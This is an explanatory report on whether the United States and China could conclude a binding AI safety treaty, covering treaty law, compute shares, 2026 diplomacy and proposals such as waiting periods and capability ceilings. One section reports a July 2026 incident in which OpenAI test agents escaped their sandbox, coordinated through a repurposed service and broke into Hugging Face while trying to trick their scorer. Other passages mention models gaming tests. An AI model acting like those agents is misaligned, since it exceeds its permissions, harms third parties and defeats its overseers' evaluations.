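# Prospects for a Binding AI Safety Treaty That Includes the United States and China

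## What would a binding AI safety treaty be, and why must it include the United States and China?

A binding AI safety treaty would be a written agreement between states, governed by international law, that sets rules for the most capable AI systems to prevent very large-scale harm. The United States and China, the two leading powers in advanced AI and rivals in the field, have no such treaty with each other as of early December 2026. People who study the subject disagree about whether the two countries could conclude one, and keep it, by the mid-2040s.

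### What makes an agreement binding

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title and whether it consists of one document or several. The 1984 agreement between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong, for example, is a treaty even though its title is "Joint Declaration". According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a 1999 glossary, the governments must have intended to create legal rights and duties.

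States become bound in stages. Negotiators agree on a text, and representatives sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to the terms, but it does oblige the state to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, at least until the state makes clear that it will not join. The state consents to be bound later, when it ratifies, which gives its government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. The duties begin to apply when the treaty enters into force. The treaty normally sets the conditions for this, but if it does not, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound.

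Years can pass between these steps. The Vienna Convention itself opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. The United States signed it but has never ratified it. This matters less than one might expect, because states already accepted most of its rules as customary law.

Under the United Nations convention, the parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith and may not use domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. Even a binding treaty lets parties withdraw where its terms allow, a serious breach by one side can give the other grounds to suspend or end it, and no world police force enforces it.

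Governments also make political commitments, which are public promises to each other that create no legal obligation. The United Nations guide gives the example of the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, whose drafters wanted to declare aspirations without creating binding duties. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, by contrast, is a treaty that obliges its parties to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A party that neglects this duty breaks international law, whereas a government that neglects the Rio principles may suffer some embarrassment.

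A confidence-building measure requires less than either. It is a step, usually voluntary, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting each side's capabilities. One example is the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced after a summit with China in September 2026.

### The technology in plain terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To train such a model, a company runs enormous amounts of text, computer code and other data through a program that gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the results are good. These numbers, called weights, are stored in a set of files, and anyone who has a copy, including a thief, can run the model with enough hardware.

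The hardware consists mainly of AI chips, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Compute is the amount of processing used to train or run a model, and engineers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Analysts more often measure a stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", which express chips of different makes as a number of H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

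A data centre is the building that holds the chips, along with the power supply and cooling they need. The Chinese company Huawei has one in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts it at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for the computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. The site is small by American standards, with 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of Epoch AI's research.

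Epoch AI bases its Horinger estimates partly on satellite images. Compute features so heavily in thinking about AI treaties partly because outsiders can photograph a data centre of that size but not a set of weights or a better training method.

### The dangers, and one case

A safety treaty would address two broad kinds of danger. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. The other is misuse, in which the system obeys a user who wants to do harm. The most important forms of misuse for a treaty to address are cyber attacks, such as breaking into the computers that run a hospital or a power grid, and biological attacks, in which a model might give an attacker the expertise they lack to make or spread a pathogen.

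Something close to loss of control happened on a limited scale in July 2026. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, meaning that each copy worked through a task by itself using software tools, inside a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found a way onto the internet through an internal service for installing software, turned the same service into a message board, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets.

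OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. There had been an earlier chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a previous test run, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

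No person had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the attack happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they tried to trick the automatic scorer. According to the investigation, they entered Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made answers, though it also describes agents reasoning at length about the scoring.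 Both accounts include agents that noted in their recorded reasoning that the target lay outside their task, but carried on.

OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigation covered and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what they flag in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI's staff stopped the agents once they understood what was going on, so this was a lapse of days rather than the lasting loss of control that safety researchers fear most. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and expects many models from other developers, including open-source models, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a treaty that applied only to products on the market would not have covered it. The same abilities would also serve someone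 who ordered an attack on purpose, and OpenAI lists the adoption of such agent collectives by hostile groups among the threats it now expects.

### How much of frontier AI is American or Chinese

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. All other countries combined have the other 18% or so.

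China's share seems to be around a tenth, with real uncertainty in both directions, and estimates depend a good deal on what is counted. Counting chips by owner, regardless of location, gives a smaller share than customs records do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. That figure leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total of 17.1 million, so the median would add about four percentage points and bring the ownership figure close to the 10% from customs records. An older measure, in Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*,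 gave China 15% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025.

The two countries are much closer in the number of models they produce. According to The Next Web's (2026) report on the Stanford survey, American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China produced 30, up from 15 the year before. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", but the gap in quality is also small. The best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, and the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025. Newer models have come out since, so the gap may be different today. Together, the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, with data to August 2026.

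A treaty binds only the states that join it, so these shares limit what one could achieve. An agreement among all countries except the United States and China would cover perhaps a fifth of the compute and very few of the leading models. If China joined but the United States did not, the treaty would still leave out most of the chips and more than half of the leading models.

A treaty that included the United States but not China would cover most frontier development on paper, but American developers would have to accept limits while a competitor a few percentage points behind accepted none and could overtake them. A shortage of chips might prevent China from doing so in the next few years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. But that shortage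 is a poor basis for a treaty meant to last for decades, and Chinese developers have so far come close to the American ones with a fraction of their compute.

For some purposes, a treaty would need help from outside the United States and China. Stanford HAI points out that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A treaty that tried to track chips from the factory onwards would need TSMC's cooperation.

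### By when, and what would count

"Within about two decades" means that a treaty is in force for both the United States and China by the mid-2040s. If the treaty required ratification, a text that both presidents had signed but either country had not ratified by then would not count. The period includes five American presidential elections, from 2028 to 2044, so the present leaders' attitudes are less decisive than they seem. Two decades is also a very long time in AI. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and at that rate it grows about 36-fold in three years. That growth presumably cannot continue for twenty years, but people negotiating in the 2030s would still be dealing with systems that nobody can describe now.

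People who argue about whether a treaty is likely often fail to distinguish between outcomes that are much easier or harder to reach. The easiest is a binding text of any kind. For instance, the United States and China could legally commit to warn each other promptly about an incident like the one in July. That agreement would be a treaty even if it set no limits and gave neither side a way to check on the other.

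A text with verification also sets out how the parties collect and assess evidence that each is meeting its obligations, perhaps through declarations of large data centres or visits by inspectors. A text that limits development forbids or caps something a country would otherwise be free to do, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute.

A treaty can have limits or verification without having both. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate, and an AI treaty could open data centres to inspectors without limiting what their owners do inside. Since a treaty with either feature is also a binding text, some binding text by the mid-2040s is at least as likely as either of these more ambitious versions, and probably much more likely. But a text with neither limits nor verification might do much less for safety. A duty to warn,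 for example, would not have kept OpenAI's agents in their sandboxes, and the company could hardly have warned anyone of a break-in that it did not know about until a week after it had ended.

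## What have the United States and China agreed about AI so far?

As far as the public record shows, the United States and China have not accepted any legal duty to each other specifically about AI. Since 2023 they have joined one international declaration, held talks, made a joint promise about nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Most of these commitments are a sentence or two long. The only public record of the newest, on military decisions, seems to be a television statement by an American cabinet member.

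### From Bletchley to Lima, 2023–2024

Both governments joined the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union issued on 1 November 2023 at a summit on AI safety in England. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by accident or by intent. They resolved to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop policies to address them, while accepting that countries' approaches might differ. The declaration is a political commitment and does not commit governments to any specific action or deadline. The two countries soon stopped signing the same texts. China attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the summit statement and the United States refused.

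The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them in California the previous November. The officials made no commitments and issued no joint statement. Afterwards the American side said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. There was no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

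Biden and Xi's last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, produced one substantive statement on AI. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese government reported the same point. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear statement is a political commitment like the Bletchley text, but it is much more precise, because one can at least imagine a clear breach of it. Neither country would breach it if a computer wrongly reported incoming missiles to a human commander, even if the commander had only minutes to decide and no way to check. The United States also did not have to change its nuclear policy, which had required a human "in the loop" since 2022. Neither government then published a procedure for showing that it was complying.

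### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the agenda when President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit records a shared aim of "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation to Xi to visit Washington in the autumn. China also announced a dialogue on AI as one of the results, but gave no date. The United States had made no similar announcement when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, which calls the summit's discussion of AI and chips "surprisingly muted".

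For some time, only one of the two countries had announced the dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, described the new consultation channels as an "uncertain promise".

### The two texts of September 2026

By September, worries about catastrophic risk had moved AI to the top of the agenda for the next summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi arrived. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent focused on creating a channel for incidents.

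Trump and Xi talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office on 24 September. The White House published a fact sheet on the results late the next evening, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own version on 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both, which are compared below.

| | White House | State Council |
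|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

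The White House and State Council versions of the agreement match closely enough that officials must have settled most of the wording together. The obvious difference is the name of the technology. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The word normally means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, and a channel for incidents involving that kind of AI would have nothing to report yet. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the State Council then used "artificial intelligence" throughout its account.

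The two governments used different nouns for the technology in texts published a day apart. The difference does no harm in a fact sheet, but it would matter a good deal in a treaty, because the definition of the technology determines which systems the duties apply to.

The two texts are best described as a political commitment to create a confidence-building measure, not as a treaty. Their informality alone doesn't settle this, because the legal definition of a treaty ignores titles. In a 1994 case between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice treated the signed minutes of a meeting as a binding agreement. But in September 2026 the United States and China each published a separate summary, with no common document that both had signed, and the summaries use diplomatic wording ("exchange views", "agreed to establish").

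### What the incident channel leaves open

The governments have published almost nothing about how the channel would work, so the comparison some commentators have made to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow is premature.

The White House did not define which incidents should trigger a warning, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Stan also reports that, before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent gave two examples at the time, out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arab48 news report *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

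His examples leave out attacks by the two governments, which are presumably what each side worries about most. According to CSIS, Trump told reporters after the May summit that he had raised cyber attacks with Xi and that Xi had brought up American attacks in reply. If an AI-driven attack brought down a Chinese bank's systems, officials in Beijing would first want to know whether the US government was behind it. A channel could help them find out, if each side believed the other's answers.

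OpenAI's July incident shows how hard it is to set the trigger. It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face was a threat to national security and, if so, whether it was a threat to China's. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the US government would have had a stronger reason to call Beijing but also a stronger reason to hesitate, since it would have had to admit that American software had attacked a Chinese company. A channel between governments also depends on companies telling their own governments in time, which neither September text covers.

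It is also unclear who would receive a warning sent through the channel. Arab48 points out that the White House named no agency to run it. Bessent negotiated it, but a finance ministry is not the natural place to send an urgent warning about out-of-control software.

Berkowitz observes that neither side has explained what kind of notification it would give the other. A bare statement that something has gone wrong would help prevent a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't help anyone stop the agents. To do that, engineers on the other side would need technical details, such as which weaknesses the agents were using and which addresses they were working from. Those details would also show a rival what the model can do and where American or Chinese systems are vulnerable. I expect the negotiators to find the content of a warning the hardest part to agree on, and there is no public sign that they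 have started on it.

The channel was apparently not yet finished on 10 November. That day, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries were setting it up so that either could promptly warn the other, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik International.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In the same speech, Bessent described the dialogue's purpose more specifically than the September texts did. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also expected them to compare ways of keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

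The part about testing matters because two governments that wanted to forbid models with some dangerous ability would first have to agree on how to measure it. If their testers had already compared methods, they would be closer to agreeing. But the testing was only an expectation, and the American side alone has stated it on the record.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). According to the official Chinese account from the news agency Xinhua, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". He had used almost the same phrase in Washington.

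A day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the major achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua's summary of the meeting does not mention military decisions, and neither government appears to have put the understanding in writing, so it rests on Bessent's account.

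That leaves its scope unclear, because Bessent described it in more than one way. One version was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover even a single drone choosing a single target. Another was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This second version would restrict very little, since it is hard to picture either country starting a major operation with no human involved, and once a person had given the order, the drones could do the rest by themselves. The difference already matters for the United States. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, notes that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

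The Lima promise of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more if the broad version is right, but it is much less well documented, and a Chinese official could deny it without having to explain away a text.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. The Korea Times had read the "next exchange" in the September text to mean the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. If a conversation between the presidents counts, the two governments met their deadline. Reports of the summit do not describe a separate meeting of officials or specialists, which would be needed to work out testing methods or the rules of the channel.

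The next occasion for an agreement is the G20 summit of large economies, which the United States will host in Miami in December. Reuters reported in November that Trump and Xi were likely to meet there, for the fourth time that year. The G20 is unlikely to agree on common rules for AI because, according to Stan, the United States has asked the group not to govern the technology. Trump and Xi could still agree between themselves on an agency to run the channel, for example, or on a written version of what Bessent described.

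### What each government says it wants

Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Trump told the assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He said the country would encourage the technology and not hold it back, but would also watch it closely. Two days later, hours before he received Xi, he wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the US Department of Justice. After the two leaders agreed on the new dialogue, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan).

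At the Shenzhen summit, Trump again opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Afterwards, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, and at a press conference on 20 November he announced that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". But he did not want regulation "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd, who collected these remarks for *The Epoch Times*, asked the White House for more details of the agreement but had received no answer by publication.

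These statements can be consistent. Trump has ruled out international bodies and rules for everyone, but he has not ruled out a bargain with Xi, so a treaty between the two countries would not contradict his position. Judging by what he has said he would accept, it would have to impose few burdens. The phrase "joint guardrails" should not be given too much weight, because nobody has said what the guardrails are.

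China's stated position is more favorable to international rules, and it comes with demands. Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China supports human control of AI, a system of testing and risk assessment, and United Nations discussions about an international institution to govern AI. China also insists that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to cut others off from the supply chain. The last objection is a fairly clear reference to American export controls on chips.

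In July 2025 the Chinese government released an AI action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang presented both in Shanghai, where he said that AI governance was fragmented and warned that the technology must not become an "exclusive game" for a few countries or companies. Deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu then offered to host the organisation in Shanghai, at a round table with representatives of more than thirty countries, including Russia, Germany and South Korea. InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025), a Greek report on the event, describes two emerging camps, with China relying on multilateral cooperation and the United States on deregulation and its traditional allies. The plan focuses heavily on sharing technology, through open-source software and help for poorer countries. Those aims are reasonable, but they do not limit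 frontier AI, and openly sharing the most capable models would make some limits harder to enforce.

Calls for tighter regulation had been growing in the United States for weeks before the September summit. On the day of the summit, Trump claimed in a post that leaving AI where it is was "China's position also". The Chinese foreign ministry described the talks differently. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes its account, in which Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and Trump agreed that they should strengthen cooperation. Each side reported that the other had come to share its view. In the remarks that Chinese sources published from Washington and Shenzhen, Xi talked about misuse, safety risks and human control, but not the pace of development. Trump may well have been right that Beijing does not want to slow down, but the main evidence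 for this is his own claim.

### A foundation, or as much as the relationship will bear

Optimists can point to how quickly the two governments moved in 2026. In May only China would announce a dialogue, by September both governments had published nearly the same sentences about it, and by November an American cabinet member was talking about comparing tests of unreleased models. Fudan University (2026), in an analysis on the website of its centre for AI governance, credits the Beijing summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries and considers the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Trump's party suffered setbacks in the November midterm elections, but Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan, told the *Global Times* that this had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

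On this view, agreements this limited are normal at an early stage. Officials who have practised warning each other about small incidents will know whom to trust in a large one, and any later treaty would need a shared vocabulary for tests and incidents anyway.

The sceptical reading is that these agreements have not required either government to give anything up. Bessent himself said that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". The same is true of everything else on the list: neither country has agreed to train a smaller model, delay a release, open a building to inspectors or forgo a weapon it wanted. If the two countries agree easily only when they give up nothing, a series of such agreements is little evidence of whether either would accept one that required a real sacrifice.

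Meanwhile the two countries have competed as hard as before. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi had told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". If China wants access to chips in return for accepting limits on AI, Washington is becoming less willing to offer it. When Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he also called Chinese models dangerous and argued that America's best defence was for its own companies to stay at the frontier, a view that gives the US government a reason to refuse any limit that binds those companies.

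The Geneva talks are the most worrying precedent for the current dialogue. They also followed a warm summit, and they stopped after one session. The current dialogue is backed by two presidents who have met three times in a year. That is a real advantage, but it also makes the dialogue dependent on them, because a new US president in 2029 could drop a fact sheet as easily as the current one issued it.

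On balance, the sceptics describe the record more accurately, but it does not support their stronger claim that the two countries can agree to nothing more. Neither government is known to have proposed a burdensome limit that the other refused. Washington and Beijing could already try an easier test by naming the offices that will answer the channel, defining an incident, and using the channel the next time an AI agent escapes human control. None of these steps would slow either country down. If they cannot manage them within a year or two, it will be hard to believe that they could agree on inspections.

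## What would a treaty forbid or require?

The agreements of 2026 left both countries free to build whatever AI they liked. A treaty could go further, with measures ranging from a duty to report accidents to a ban on training any new model as large as the leading ones of 2025. Most proposed treaties exist only as outlines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the main exception, a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence built with present methods a threat to human survival.

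### Reports, tests and prohibitions

The least demanding treaty would make reporting through the incident channel of September 2026 a legal duty. Governments adopted a similar convention for nuclear accidents a few months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It obliges a state to notify any country an accident may affect, and to give the time, place and nature of the release. The United States and China both belong to it. An AI version would also need each country to make its own companies report incidents to it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) lists a similar duty among the proposals for American law that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published on 30 November 2026.

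The treaty would need to define carefully when the reporting deadline starts. If it starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that monitors its agents poorly has less to report. If it starts when the incident begins, a company could miss the deadline before it knew anything was wrong. The MIRI draft also lets a government with a concern question another government, which must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. This covers incidents that the other side missed or kept quiet about, though the answer may still be false.

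A stricter treaty would make countries test their models and hold back the ones that fail. Amodei's proposals suggest how this could work. According to UA.News, government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and threats to national security, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. Companies would also assess the risks before each training run and before using a model internally. Testing only before release would have missed the internal model behind most of the July activity.

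Inspectors cannot test a model before it is trained, because it does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict models according to what they can do, but point out that nobody can confidently predict this in advance. Before training, inspectors could examine only the developer's preparations, such as its security against theft and its plans for monitoring. Once the model exists they can test it properly, but it may behave well because it recognises the test. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that he expects this awareness to increase as models improve. If he is right, passing a test would become weaker evidence that a model is safe.

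Sharing detailed test results would reveal to a rival what a country's models can do. A treaty could instead let each country test its own models by an agreed method and report only whether they passed. That would protect secrets, but each government would have to trust the other's report.

Other proposals would prohibit particular uses or behaviours. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 scientists, former officials and other public figures signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its examples include bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on AI systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down. The deadline is a few weeks away, and the closest the United States and China have come to such an agreement is their non-binding Lima promise on nuclear weapons.

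A ban on a particular use of AI restrains governments, but it can require them to give up little. Scher and colleagues suggest that, in a hypothetical first stage, both countries declare they will not be the first to use AI-driven cyber attacks against power grids, financial systems, hospitals or elections. Neither would have to slow its research. But there is very little to inspect before an attack, and afterwards the victim would have to show who did it and that AI was involved.

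If a treaty banned a behaviour, such as AI copying itself without permission, the duty to prevent it would fall on the developer, because a government cannot put a model under a legal obligation. The developer would need tests to show that its models do not behave this way, so the ban would have all the difficulties of a testing rule.

### Slowing down, or stopping on a signal

Unlike these designs, Amodei's waiting period would directly limit how fast AI improves. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a more capable successor. After training a significantly more powerful model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. UA.News adds that the responsible agency could extend the wait considerably, and that there would be narrow exceptions for work on safety and compliance.

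Anthropic has adopted a shorter delay of 14 days for itself, which it may lengthen over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

If training took no time and each model helped to build the next as soon as the rule allowed, a 90-day wait would permit about four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. The longer waits would therefore considerably slow a runaway process, while a 14-day wait would do little unless development became far faster than it is now. However, the rule does not limit how much each generation improves on the last, and researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited to use the new one.

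Deciding when the waiting rule applies is harder than counting the days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic's wait covers each model that "advances the frontier". A treaty would have to define that phrase in measurable terms, or a developer could make a series of small upgrades and claim that none of them counted. Someone would also have to decide which work improves future models. If an engineer asks the new model to fix a fault in the software that monitors training, that may be safety work, but the repaired software may also make the next training run go better. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which compares several rules of this kind, notes that auditors may need to tell in which interactions AI is automating AI research. They could hardly do that without seeing much of a company's internal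 work.

Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A wait of two or three months could use up most of a company's lead, which is a strong reason to want competitors, including Chinese ones, under the same rule.

A conditional treaty would not restrict AI development until agreed warning signs appeared. Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues for one in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She thinks the two countries need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid, because neither would gain from losing control of its own systems. Her possible warning signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual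 increases in compute. When the signs showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps in development would slow or stop.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, promoted since 2024 by the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, has a similar structure. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits, and a network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. The network that governments set up in 2024 did not include China, so Beijing would presumably want to join it or have a different body take on this role.

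This approach requires little today, which makes it attractive to governments that doubt the danger. But they would have to set a numerical threshold for each warning sign, and they would disagree about the thresholds. The Straits Times reports that METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate the July incident, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That might well be the rapid growth Wagman has in mind. No existing agreement specifies whether such growth should stop anyone from training a model.

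AI Futures Project would ideally replace the list of signs with a single limit on risk, which independent assessors would estimate. It gives the example of requiring companies to keep existential risk below 1% per month. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, so the choice of limit matters a great deal. Two honest assessors' estimates could also easily differ by a factor of ten.

A conditional pause would also affect the two countries unequally. American companies are slightly ahead, so they would probably reach a warning sign first. If only the country that reached it had to stop, its rival could catch up and perhaps overtake it. If both had to stop, the leader would keep its lead but would have to report the warning sign honestly. The other country would have to halt because of a warning sign it had not reached. A pause that binds both countries seems more likely to last,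 because the leader would lose less by being honest.

### A ceiling on capability

Critics of Amodei want stronger limits than a delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts think his plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. It also describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligence.

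OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a limit on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) attributes the text to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, and dates it to 30 November, the same day as Amodei's. They argue that even an AI system that perfectly shared human aims might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

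They would base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. A language model works by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Testers give it a text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ, then:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

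A lower score means better predictions. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual in the field, 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He would like developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete monitoring milestone. OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the limit.

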